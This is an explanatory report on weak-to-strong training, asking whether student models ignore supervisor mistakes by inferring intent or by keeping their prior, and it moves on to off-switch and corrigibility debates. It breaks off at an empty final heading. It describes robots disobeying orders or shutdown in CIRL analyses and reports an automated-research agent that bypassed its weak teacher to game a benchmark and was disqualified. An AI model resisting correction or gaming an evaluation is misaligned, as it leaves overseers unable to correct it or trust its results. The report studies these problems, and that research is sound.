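# Robustness to Supervisor Error and Insensitivity to Supervisor Intent

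## What it means to ignore a supervisor's errors, and why intent is in question

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then train it further, on far less data, to answer questions, follow instructions and solve problems the way they want. This second stage, called post-training, needs a supervisor, which is a person, model or program that supplies labels, worked solutions, rewards or instructions. The student is the model that receives this supervision. Its prior is what it would have tended to answer or do without the supervision, mostly as a result of pretraining.

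Strong student models often don't pick up their supervisor's mistakes. After training on wrong labels, faulty reasoning or unreliable rewards, they frequently end up better than the supervision they got. This is welcome because people increasingly have to supervise models whose work they cannot fully check. But it is also ambiguous, because the training may have barely changed the student, in which case the student would not learn the supervisor's deliberate corrections either.

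### How supervision reaches a student

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. The supervisor provides prompts, each with a response to imitate, and training adjusts the model to make those responses more probable. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. Training then maximises, in the notation of *Select and Improve* (2026),

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

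over all the supervisor's pairs. Correctness appears nowhere in that expression: a wrong response enters the sum on the same terms as a right one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, notes that this is the pretraining objective over again, but usually with a learning rate (roughly, the size of each adjustment) ten to a hundred times smaller. The student starts from a strong prior and takes small steps away from it.

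The response often includes a reasoning trace, the written steps that lead to the answer. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a large reasoning model writes the traces and a smaller model learns to reproduce both trace and answer. The supervisor in this setup is normally the stronger model. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) observes that an early error in a trace typically carries through to the end, a kind of failure that bare labels cannot have. A student can still learn something from incorrect traces.

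Reinforcement learning gives the student no text to copy. The student writes its own responses, a verifier scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. With a reward $R(x,y)$ of 1 for a correct response and 0 for any other, the quantity to maximise is the average reward over the student's own attempts:

$$\sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]$$

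The verifier can be, for example, a unit test or an exact-match check (Verma, 2026, *What Broke & Why*). It typically checks only the final answer and not the steps, according to *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026). An important limit for corrections is that the verifier can reward only answers the student produces. If every attempt at a problem earns the same score, comparing the attempts teaches the student nothing, and Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves 20–80% of the time.

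Weak-to-strong training is an experimental set-up more than a method. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to study how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, and put a small model in the place of the people. They fine-tune the small model on correct labels and have it label fresh examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tune a much larger pretrained model on those labels. For comparison, they also train the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. The score they report is the performance gap recovered:

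$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student gets 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matched its supervisor would have a PGR of 0, and the students in these experiments usually score higher.

### Two readings of the same success

There are two possible explanations for a student being more accurate than the labels it trained on. On the intent reading, the labels were a noisy statement of what the supervisor meant, and the student may have recovered that intention without learning the noise. On the prior reading, the student may have already tended towards good answers. Training established what kind of task it faced and what form the reply should take, and the mistakes in the labels never changed that tendency much.

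Researchers have tended to state their aims in terms of the supervisor's intent but build their methods on the student's prior. Burns and colleagues hope the student will learn what the supervisor intends without copying its errors. They add a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, including those that contradict the labels. This is a sensible way to avoid copying mistakes, but the term applies whether or not the contradicted label was a mistake.

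The same thing happens in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a newer paper by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in which agents running on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, searched for better weak-to-strong methods. One method they found estimates how reliable each weak label is and uses Bayes' rule to combine that estimate with the strong model's own prediction. It recovered 78% of the performance gap on a dataset of chat preferences. When a label looks unreliable, the method falls back on the strong model's prediction. This is the right behaviour if the label is simply wrong. But if the label was a correction, and looked unreliable because it contradicted the strong model, it is hard to see what would stop the method from overriding it.

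The two readings overlap in mechanism. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) bases the hopeful case on simplicity. Neural networks tend to fit simple functions first. If a pretrained model already has a strong grasp of the relevant concept, the intended behaviour may be a simpler fit to the feedback than the supervisor's garbled version of it, and the model may therefore correct the errors as it learns. In that case, the model reaches the supervisor's intent through its prior. The readings differ in their predictions only when the supervisor wants something that the prior does not favour. The student would then follow the supervisor on the intent reading, but keep to its prior on the other. When the supervisor wants what the student would have done anyway, right answers are equally good evidence for both readings.

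There is decent evidence that a student can sometimes score as well using only its prior as it would with a perfect supervisor. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, fine-tuned pretrained models on labels that the models themselves generated, with no outside supervision. Their algorithm searches for a set of labels in which each label is easy to predict from the others and no two contradict each other. On a test of common misconceptions and a task of checking solutions to school mathematics problems, the fine-tuned models scored as well as models trained on correct labels.

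The prior reading also fits Lambert's general view that most of the potential is already in the pretrained model and post-training draws it out. But Lambert thinks this view probably holds only for lighter post-training, not for the compute-intensive kind that frontier models now get. So the prior reading may well be truer of a short fine-tuning run than of months of reinforcement learning.

The supervision also affects what the student learns. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies pretraining as essential for a student to surpass a weak supervisor, which fits the view that the student relies on its prior. But in the paper's analysis, improvement also stalls at a level set by the supervisor's bias, and a student that ignored its supervisor altogether would not have this limit. Harris and colleagues give one reason why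 students learn some of the supervisor's errors. A systematic error, such as a preference for answers that flatter the user, can be a simple rule that accounts for much of the feedback, so training favours it.

Some gains may need neither explanation. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a teacher and a student that both do linear regression over the same class of functions, so the student has no advantage in knowledge or capacity. The student can still outperform the teacher, without anything resembling an inference about the teacher's intent. It sees only a limited number of the teacher's labels, so its solution can't reproduce the teacher's function exactly, errors included.

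### A billing example

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 billing problems, and 200 of the labels don't match standard arithmetic. One of those 200 problems is to find the price of 50 items at $2.49 each, less 10%. Each item costs $2.241 after the discount, so standard arithmetic gives $112.05.

In case A, the 200 labels are slips. The supervisor typed $121.05 in one, forgot a discount in another, and misread a quantity in a third. No rule connects the slips, and the supervisor would take back every one.

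In case B the company rounds every intermediate result down to the cent, so the discounted item costs $2.24 and fifty of them cost $112.00. The rule changes the answers to 200 of the 1,000 problems, and all 1,000 labels are exactly what the supervisor wants. Some real billing rules are similar. HMRC's *Rounding on invoices and rounding at retailers*, guidance from the British tax authority, lets businesses that issue invoices round down the value-added tax payable, although HMRC's ordinary rule is to round half a penny or more up.

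Suppose a student answers by standard arithmetic, whatever labels it trained on. It agrees with 800 labels in each case. In case A, it gets all 1,000 problems right and scores 20 percentage points higher than its supervisor. In case B, it misses the 200 problems whose answers the rule is meant to change, so it has failed to learn the rule, which was the only new thing the supervisor had to teach it.

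An ordinary mathematics benchmark gives this student the same score in both cases because the answer key follows standard arithmetic. PGR also fails to distinguish the cases if the scorer treats standard arithmetic as correct. In both, the supervisor gets 80% and the student and the ceiling get 100%, so the student recovers the whole gap and PGR is 1. If the scorer instead uses the company's rule for case B, the supervisor gets 100% and the student gets 80% for the same answers.

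A PGR calculated from correct labels rewards right answers regardless of their source, so it reveals little about whether a student used its supervisor. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the agents' search for weak-to-strong methods, describes an agent that noticed the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually correct. The agent dropped the weak teacher and had the strong model always pick the most common answer. Anthropic detected this and disqualified the entry.

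### Three measures

Distinguishing case A from case B requires at least two numbers, one for mistakes and one for corrections. The definitions below are this report's own, not standard ones.

Error adoption is the share of cases in which the student reproduces the supervisor's mistake. Among new cases that a deliberate correction covers, correction uptake is the share in which the student follows it. Discrimination is correction uptake minus error adoption.

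The word "new" is needed because a student could memorise the 200 labels of case B without learning the rule. A fair test would use a problem absent from training, such as the price of 30 items at $3.33 each, less 10%. Standard arithmetic gives $89.91, while the company's rule gives $89.70.

| Student | Error adoption | Correction uptake | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
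| Copies everything | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tells mistakes from corrections | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Real students will fall somewhere in between, and ranking them by discrimination can give a different order than a robustness benchmark does. A student that adopts 10% of the supervisor's errors and follows 15% of the corrections looks robust, but its discrimination is only 0.05. A student that adopts 30% of the errors and follows 90% of the corrections would do worse on the benchmark, but its discrimination is 0.60, and a supervisor could steer it.

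Burns and colleagues already measure how often the student agrees with the supervisor, separately for questions the supervisor gets right and questions it gets wrong. Agreement on the questions it gets wrong is the same as error adoption. Their set-up has no counterpart to correction uptake, because they treat the correct label as the only thing worth learning from the weak model and count every departure from it as an error.

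The closest work to the full scheme is research on simulated pupils. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) trains models on consistent mathematical misconceptions and scores them separately on problems where the misconception applies and problems where it doesn't. Naive training made the models overgeneralise, so they also got worse at problems where the misconception doesn't apply. Mixing correct examples into the training data fixed this. The billing student could also overgeneralise, by rounding down where the company's rule doesn't apply, and measuring correction uptake would not detect it. A proper test needs control problems that the correction does not cover.

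Discrimination can also be high simply because a rounding policy is easy to learn, while slips follow no rule that a student could generalise. A student that learned every pattern it could, right or wrong, would score close to 1 when case A is compared with case B, even if it couldn't tell mistakes from corrections. The comparison is much more informative when the mistakes also follow a rule.

### Why this matters for oversight

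Supervision changes little when it agrees with the student's prior. It is useful when the prior is wrong, or when the prior is right about the world but doesn't match what the supervisor wants. A student that keeps to its prior fails in both cases.

In a small experiment, Wen, Ankner and colleagues built pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentions the sun, and labeled that one the better poem every time. Their unsupervised method, which had matched correct labels on the standard tasks, did no better than chance. A model can't infer a preference for poems about the sun from its existing idea of a good poem. Someone has to supply that preference, and the student has to learn it. The same is true of a company's billing rule or a developer's decision that a model should stop doing something it does by default.

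Whether a student should keep to its prior depends on the prior, and the experiments of Harris and colleagues include a good one and a bad one. In the first experiment, ordinary fine-tuning on politically slanted answers lowered a model's even-handedness score from 82.0% to 49.8%, so ignoring the supervisor would have been better. In the second, a model had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct, and before any training it already called 47.4% of wrong answers correct. The researchers trained it with prompts that stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed, then tested it with a label for an evaluator who could not be swayed at all. In nine training runs that differed only in their random seed, six models learned to respond to the label and three kept the original habit. This was not a clean correction, since the reward partly favoured agreement with the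 user, but a developer who trained the model only once would have had about a one-in-three chance of getting a model that kept the habit.

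## How a student could tell a mistake from a deliberate correction

When a label contradicts the student's prior, the supervisor may have slipped, may believe something false, or may want something the student didn't expect. Each cause makes some labels more probable than others, so a student could in principle infer from the labels what the supervisor wants. Fine-tuning only makes the labels more probable and doesn't require the model to make this inference. Comparing the student with an ideal reasoner is still useful, because if an ideal reasoner can't tell a mistake from a correction, no student can do it reliably from the same evidence.

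### Orders as evidence of what a person wants

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot (the student) that decides whether to follow each order from a person (the supervisor). They share a goal, but only the supervisor knows what it is.

Each action $a$ has a list of numerical features $\phi(a)$, such as its speed or its distance from a wall. The reward for the action is the weighted sum $\theta^\top \phi(a)$, where the weights $\theta$ represent how much the person cares about each feature. The robot sees the features and must estimate the weights from the orders.

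The person is "noisily rational", which means that they order better actions more often but sometimes order a bad one. In the simplest version of the model, where each round is independent of the last, the probability of order $o$ is

$$P(o \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\theta^\top \phi(o)/\beta)}{\sum_a \exp(\theta^\top \phi(a)/\beta)}$$

A person with a small $\beta$ nearly always orders the best action, and a person with a very large $\beta$ orders at random. If the only two actions are worth 2 and 1, a person with $\beta = 1$ orders the better one 73% of the time, and a person with $\beta = 0.25$ orders it 98% of the time.

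Milli and colleagues track two quantities. Obedience is the probability that the robot follows the current order. The autonomy advantage is the extra reward the person can expect from the robot's own choice $a_R$, compared with the order:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\theta^\top \phi(a_R) - \theta^\top \phi(o)\right]$$

A blindly obedient robot always has an advantage of zero. Another robot could use all the orders so far to work out which action has the highest expected reward. If its model of the person is right, this robot can't do worse on average than the obedient one. It can always follow the order, and it has already counted that order as evidence, so it disobeys only when it expects another action to be better. The two robots behave identically only if the person never makes a mistake.

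The robot obeys less as it learns. Early on, the current order is a large part of the robot's evidence about the weights. After many orders it has a good estimate of them, and one surprising order hardly changes that estimate. Eventually it follows an order only when the order is the best action available. Error-prone people gain the most from such a robot in the long run, but they have to wait longer for the gain because their orders are noisier evidence.

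This is the most favourable case for the intent reading, since the student ignores mistakes because it has learned what the supervisor wants. But the model also holds $\theta$ fixed. If a company adopted its rounding-down rule after years of ordinary invoices, a robot that had learned from those invoices would take the new labels for mistakes, at least for a while, and it would do so for longer the better it had learned the old goal.

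### When the student has no concept of what the supervisor wants

The guarantee depends on the robot having the right set of features. In simulations with ten actions per round, Milli and colleagues gave some robots too many features and others too few. These robots had no prior over the weights and used maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that made the past orders most probable.

Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still reached the largest possible advantage in the end. Robots with missing features were not obedient enough, and their advantage could be negative, meaning the person would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed. An order that makes sense only because of a missing feature looks like a mistake to the robot.

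A maximum-likelihood robot can sometimes detect this problem. It should follow the first order it gets unless no weights would make that order the best choice, which should be rare if the robot has the right features. For example, if three actions have the features $(-1,-1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the middle one is never the single best choice.

Milli and colleagues have the robot obey every order during a trial period. For each order, the robot checks whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it received. If the answer is often no, the robot probably lacks a feature, so it keeps obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when they weren't.

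This test seems hard to use on a language model. It works because a maximum-likelihood robot has no prior that could outweigh its first order. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a prior may reject a first order even when some weights would justify it. A pretrained model has a very strong prior, so its refusal to follow a first instruction may not show whether it lacks a concept.

The test can also miss errors in how the robot classifies actions. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagines a person who always orders the better of two actions, and a robot that treats the two as one action and always carries out the worse version. The robot predicts every order and passes the test, but keeps doing the wrong thing. A billing student that compared answers only to the nearest dollar would have the same problem. It would record $112.00 as agreement with standard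 arithmetic and never notice that there was a rule to learn.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, take a more general approach. Their robot arm estimates the person's weights together with a confidence level, which measures how well any weights at all explain what the person did. They compare three demonstrations of moving a cup, given to a robot that knows about efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop:

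- A simulated, perfect demonstration of keeping the cup near the table led the robot to the right weights with high confidence.
- A real person's imperfect demonstration of the same thing also led to the right weights, with lower confidence.
- A simulated, perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body left the robot's belief spread almost evenly over all weights, at the lowest confidence levels.

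The last demonstration contained no error. The robot had no feature for distance from the person, so a flawless demonstration looked to it like noise. (Theories of weak-to-strong training have a geometric version of this, in which a student cannot fit the part of its labels that lies outside the functions it can represent.)

When a robot can't explain a person's input, Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could stop and ask for clarification if the two are working jointly. If the robot gets only occasional corrections while carrying out a task, they suggest that it may be appropriate to dismiss the correction and carry on. Their method also dismisses the input when the robot's confidence falls to zero, because every set of weights then explains the input equally well and the robot's belief returns to its prior. A student can therefore reason correctly about intent and still discard a deliberate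 correction because it can't represent what the correction is about.

Low confidence is a warning sign, but Bobu and colleagues point out that it may not appear. A robot with a rich set of hypotheses can often explain an unfamiliar correction fairly well as a familiar one plus a little noise. It would then need much more input to discover that no single hypothesis fits everything. This problem seems especially relevant to large language models, which can represent very many hypotheses.

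One answer is to teach the robot the missing feature directly. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the person guides the robot from states where the feature is strong to states where it is absent, for example from above a laptop to well away from it. The robot learns the feature from these movements and adds it to its model. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) removes a different ambiguity. Pushing a robot's arm changes many features at once, so the robot can't be sure which one the person meant. If the person moves an object instead and the robot's motion stays the same, only that object can explain the correction.

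### Any behaviour fits any goal

Even a student with every concept it needs has to assume something about how the supervisor turns goals into behaviour. Milli and colleagues assume noisy rationality, but people also make systematic mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer can infer without knowing how rational a person is.

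They split a person into a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. The person's behaviour is a policy $\pi$, a list of what the person would do in every situation, so $p(R) = \pi$. The observer knows $\pi$ and wants to recover $R$.

A student can't tell a mistake from a deliberate correction by observing behaviour alone, without further assumptions. For any behaviour $\pi$ and any reward function, there is a planner that produces $\pi$ from that reward function, such as one that ignores the reward function and always produces $\pi$. More observation can't help, because this holds even when the observer knows everything the person would do. A robot that acts on a reward function chosen from behaviour alone can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

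In the billing example, the label $112.00 could equally come from a supervisor who wants to round down and calculates correctly, or from one who wants standard arithmetic and wrongly believes that it requires rounding down.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out some absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be by this measure. In one, the person wants nothing and follows $\pi$ blindly. In another, the person wants only to do whatever $\pi$ prescribes at each moment. Every sensible explanation also has a reversed version, in which the person wants the exact opposite and consistently acts against that desire. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same, and they add very little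 to the program's length.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any reasonable programming language. They also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. They point out, for example, that a full account of human biases would be very long and that nobody has found a simple way to derive people's goals from their behaviour.

These arguments show that the sensible explanation is complex, but not that it is more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. If people really do act on goals through biased planning, that shortest program might well contain the goals and the biases. This objection seems fair, but it doesn't rule out the reversed explanation. That explanation is still only slightly longer than the sensible one, so simplicity could favour the right answer by a small margin at most.

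A language model also has words and context to go on, but formally the theorem applies to words too. If a supervisor writes "we round down on purpose", that sentence is one more piece of behaviour, and whatever the supervisor wanted, some planner would produce it. To believe the sentence, the student has to assume that people usually mean what they write.

In practice, though, a pretrained model already has assumptions about people. Armstrong and Mindermann think people understand one another because they share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Pretraining text is full of people applying these assumptions when they apologise for slips, explain policies or accuse each other of getting things wrong. To predict such text well, a model has to learn when people would call something a mistake, so it needn't work this out from first principles.

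The theorem allows for a language model to recognise a deliberate correction, but only by relying on prior assumptions, which come mostly from pretraining. If the pretraining text contains many more arithmetic mistakes than unusual rounding policies, it is reasonable for the model to treat an odd label as a mistake.

### The billing example with probabilities

Suppose a student considers three explanations for labels that depart from standard arithmetic. The numbers are invented for illustration.

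- The supervisor is deliberately applying the rounding rule. The student gives this a prior probability of 0.001.
- The supervisor has a systematic misconception about rounding, which produces exactly the same labels. Its prior probability is 0.01.
- The supervisor is making random slips. This has the remaining 0.989.

Under the rule or the misconception, the label on an affected problem always equals the rounded-down answer. Assume that a random slip lands on that answer one time in a hundred. After $n$ such labels in a row, Bayes' rule gives

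$$P(\text{rule} \mid n \text{ labels}) = \frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.01 + 0.989 \times 0.01^n}$$

| Consistent labels | Deliberate rule | Misconception | Random slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 98.9% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 47.9% | 47.3% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 90.1% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 9.1% | 90.9% | 0.01% |
| 200 | 9.1% | 90.9% | practically 0% |

Two or three labels are enough to rule out slips, but more labels of this kind don't help distinguish the misconception from the deliberate rule. Both predict every label equally well, so the misconception stays ten times as probable as the rule, as it was at the start. The chance that the rule is deliberate can never pass $0.001/0.011$, or about 9%.

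If the student then gives the answer the supervisor most probably wants, it will use standard arithmetic. This is the right choice given its priors, and it will be correct in ten out of eleven such cases. In the remaining one, the rule is deliberate and the student's correction uptake is zero.

A student that infers intent as well as possible can give the same answers as one that ignores its supervisor. A student that fails to follow consistent, unexplained labels is therefore not necessarily indifferent to intent, because it may have reasonably concluded that the supervisor is confused.

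The two students should behave differently when they get information about where the labels came from. Suppose half of all supervisors with a deliberate rule would attach a note saying that the company knows its method differs from standard arithmetic, but only one in 200 supervisors with a misconception would. The note is then 100 times as probable under the rule, so it moves the odds from 10 to 1 against the rule (a 9% probability) to 10 to 1 in favour (91%). A million more labels could not do this, so experiments that supply a cue about the source are more informative than ones that only add data.

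The wording of the note matters too, because a good cue has to be one that a mistaken supervisor would be unlikely to give. A supervisor with the misconception might also write "Round down at every step", believing that this is the normal method. If a supervisor who chose the rule deliberately were only twice as likely to write the note as a mistaken one, the student's estimate that the rule is deliberate would rise to just 17%.

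New labels can also help if they cover cases where the explanations predict different labels. A supervisor who rounds down on invoices but follows the ordinary convention everywhere else probably doesn't have a general misconception about rounding.

The student could also ask the supervisor. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 and the supervisor's reply would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile whenever the penalty for asking is less than about 0.09. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, built a robot that does something similar. In their example, a person shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup and passes a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright, and the demonstrations fit both explanations equally well. The robot identifies features that vary suspiciously, tells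 the person which ones it is unsure about, and requests new demonstrations. In a simulation and a study with a real robot arm, the robot learned people's preferences significantly better with these targeted requests than with random ones.

Merker and colleagues also use a language model to supply the robot's prior over which features people are likely to care about. This is modest evidence that such models have some of the background knowledge that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs, but it doesn't show that a model would use this knowledge to interpret its own training data.

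### When the student has nothing left to learn

Asking makes sense only while the student expects to learn something from the answer. This matters for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an AI safety proposal in which a robot tries to maximise a reward that only the human knows. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) argues that this set-up naturally gives the robot "corrigible" incentives, meaning reasons to let people correct it or shut it down.

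The robot might be considering an action that is equally likely to be worth $+10$ or $-10$ to the person. If it acts on its own, the expected value is 0. If it lets the person decide, and the person stops it only when the action is bad, the expected value is 5, so the robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to defer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that this reason is temporary. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains his argument, known as "fully updated deference". A robot that is unsure what people want could let them shut it down, but by its own standards it would do better to refuse, keep learning about their preferences, and then act on what it had learned. If its way of interpreting people is flawed, it will end up with the wrong goal and no remaining reason to listen to objections.

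Stuart Russell, who founded the Berkeley centre that works on CIRL, replied that the argument relies on an absurd prior, one that gives zero probability to what people really want. With a reasonable prior, he said, the robot would stay cautious and ask permission when it wasn't sure. He added that a small error might do little harm, since a robot whose goal was 0.1% off could still give people at least 99.9% of what they wanted, probably far more than they would achieve on their own.

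Yudkowsky answered that the robot doesn't have to become certain. It stops investigating when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, and then acts given whatever uncertainty is left.

The billing example supports Yudkowsky on this narrow point. The student gives the true explanation a non-zero prior and still settles on the wrong one, because the labels can't separate the two. But Russell could reply that a credible note from the supervisor would change the student's mind. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct. In this example, the supervisor could correct the student only if the student treated the supervisor's explanation as evidence rather than as another symptom of the misconception.

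Carey describes a robot that nobody can correct by giving it information. It can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is worth either 2 or $-50$. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates $2 + 52\theta$ instead. The faulty robot then calculates a higher value for the risky action than for the safe one, whatever it is told about $\theta$.

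The faulty robot meets the bad value of $\theta$ in 5% of cases, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the game's expected value is negative whatever the human orders. A shutdown button doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The robot can learn about $\theta$ from orders, but it has no hypothesis in which its own formula is wrong. Milli and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply, because it assumes that the robot reasons from a correct model.

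Hard-coding the robot to obey the button raises the expected value to 0.9. The human orders the safe action and then shutdown. A working robot has already earned 1 by the time it shuts down, and a faulty one shuts down before it does any damage. This fix fails if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the button.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a later reply to this debate, accepts that a wrong model is a problem but points out that any method can fail if people implement it badly. It examines some less drastic changes to the off-switch game. If the game lasts 100 rounds, a robot told to shut off may instead stay on and do nothing for a round, so that it can propose a better action later. Giving the human a third option, "wait", removes this incentive. If the human sometimes orders a shutdown by mistake, the robot may ignore some shutdown orders. In most of these cases the robot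 pauses or acts cautiously, and it is unlikely to go ahead with the plan the human rejected.

That is reassuring about robots that understand the rejection, but less so about Carey's faulty robot, which takes the action the human was trying to prevent. *Human Control* (2023) likewise proves that a CIRL agent will obey shutdown orders under certain conditions, which include knowing the human's preferences, and notes that the agent can often fail to obey when the conditions don't hold. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the robot's prior and reward function are wrong. The human's most important correction would then take effect whether or not the robot understood the reason for it.

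## Training on a weaker supervisor's labels: what the student drops

Most corrections to language models have no backstop like Carey's shutdown module. The supervisor supplies labels, and the correction takes effect only if the student learns from them. Researchers can study which labels a student learns from in weak-to-strong training, because they know exactly which ones are wrong.

### The 2023 experiments

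Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. The largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. These models are long out of date, but later work still uses the study's design and its score, performance gap recovered (PGR).

Results varied a lot by task. On 22 public language datasets converted to yes-or-no questions, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to 0% of the gap with the smallest supervisors and more than 40% when student and supervisor were close in size. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred, using data from ChatGPT's training, students usually recovered only about 10%.

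So weak labels worked worst on the task that most resembles real supervision of a chatbot, and best on questions that Burns and colleagues acknowledge were probably similar to ones in the models' pretraining data. For the largest models, putting five correctly labelled examples in the prompt was competitive with fine-tuning on many of the language datasets. This fits the prior reading, since five examples can show a model what the task is but can't teach it much about the subject.

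The chess results fit less well with the idea that students ignore their supervisors, because some large students trained on very weak supervisors' labels did worse than the same models did with no fine-tuning.

### Students copy errors that follow a rule

With unlimited data, a student that fitted the weak labels perfectly would copy every error. Burns and colleagues trained their students for only a few passes through limited data. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass. On the language datasets, stopping at the point of highest accuracy, which can't be found without correct labels, would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end.

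The students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student gives the supervisor's wrong answer on at least 10%. Larger students copied fewer of these errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit them.

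Whether the student drops an error seems to depend heavily on how easily it can predict that error. Burns and colleagues flipped some correct labels in different ways, keeping the overall accuracy the same. When they flipped labels at random, the student often kept improving throughout training. When they flipped the labels of the longest prompts, the student learned the errors much faster than it learned a real weak model's errors. In the most extreme test, they gave the weak model's answer in a sentence added to every prompt, and average PGR fell to 0.002, from about 0.2 on the original tasks.

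If the supervisor in the long-prompt experiment had wanted the opposite answer on long prompts, it would have produced exactly the same labels, and what Burns and colleagues call overfitting would be the student learning a correction. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore teach a student a consistent deviation from its prior, whether or not anyone intended it. In the billing example, I expect a student would drop most of the random slips and learn at least some of the rounding rule.

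This is evidence against both simple readings. The student does more than keep to its prior, and it learns patterns that no sensible supervisor would want. Burns and colleagues add that future models will probably be much better at predicting what people say, so they may copy human errors more readily than these students copied the errors of small models.

### The confidence loss

The confidence term that Burns and colleagues use to reduce copying has a simple form. Let $f$ be the student's probability for "yes", $f_w$ the supervisor's, and $\hat f$ the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. The objective for one question is

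$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when $f$ equals the value after the comma. The formula is therefore equivalent to training the student towards a blend of the two answers, $(1-\alpha)f_w + \alpha\hat f$. The weight $\alpha$ rises from 0 over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

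Suppose a large student leans towards "no" and the supervisor's label gives "yes" a probability of 1. Without the extra term, training pushes the student's probability of "yes" towards 1. With $\alpha = 0.75$, it pushes the probability towards only 0.25, so the student keeps answering "no". This is the highest target any label can produce while the student's own answer rounds to "no". The supervisor's label is most likely to change the student's answer before $\alpha$ passes 0.5, about 13% of the way through training. After that, training on other questions can still change the student's answer to this one.

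Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold so that half the answers in each batch count as "yes", because their datasets contain equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. This threshold would also hinder a supervisor who wanted the model to say "no" much more often.

For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did this mainly by making the student copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and it could help even when those mistakes were easy to imitate. But the loss acts on both mistaken labels and deliberate corrections, so it may well also make the student adopt fewer corrections.

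Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss cuts error adoption from 0.4 to 0.2 and correction uptake from 0.6 to 0.3. The student would look more robust, but its discrimination (correction uptake minus error adoption) would have fallen from 0.2 to 0.1. Performance gap recovered (PGR) would not measure this fall.

The benefit of the confidence loss is also less certain for smaller models. The interpretability team at EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on labels from a Qwen model with half a billion. Students beat their supervisors on all 21 datasets that could show a difference. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but the average improvement was not statistically significant.

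In EleutherAI's Bayesian account of weak-to-strong training, the labels are better evidence for the weak model's rules of thumb than for the truth, but the student does better than its supervisor because its prior favours the truth strongly enough to outweigh that evidence. The team also trained a fresh copy of the student on the first student's labels, which didn't consistently help. They expected many rounds of this to lead to whatever function is most salient (most natural) to the student, even if that function had nothing to do with the original task.

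### The same misfit can be a gain or a loss

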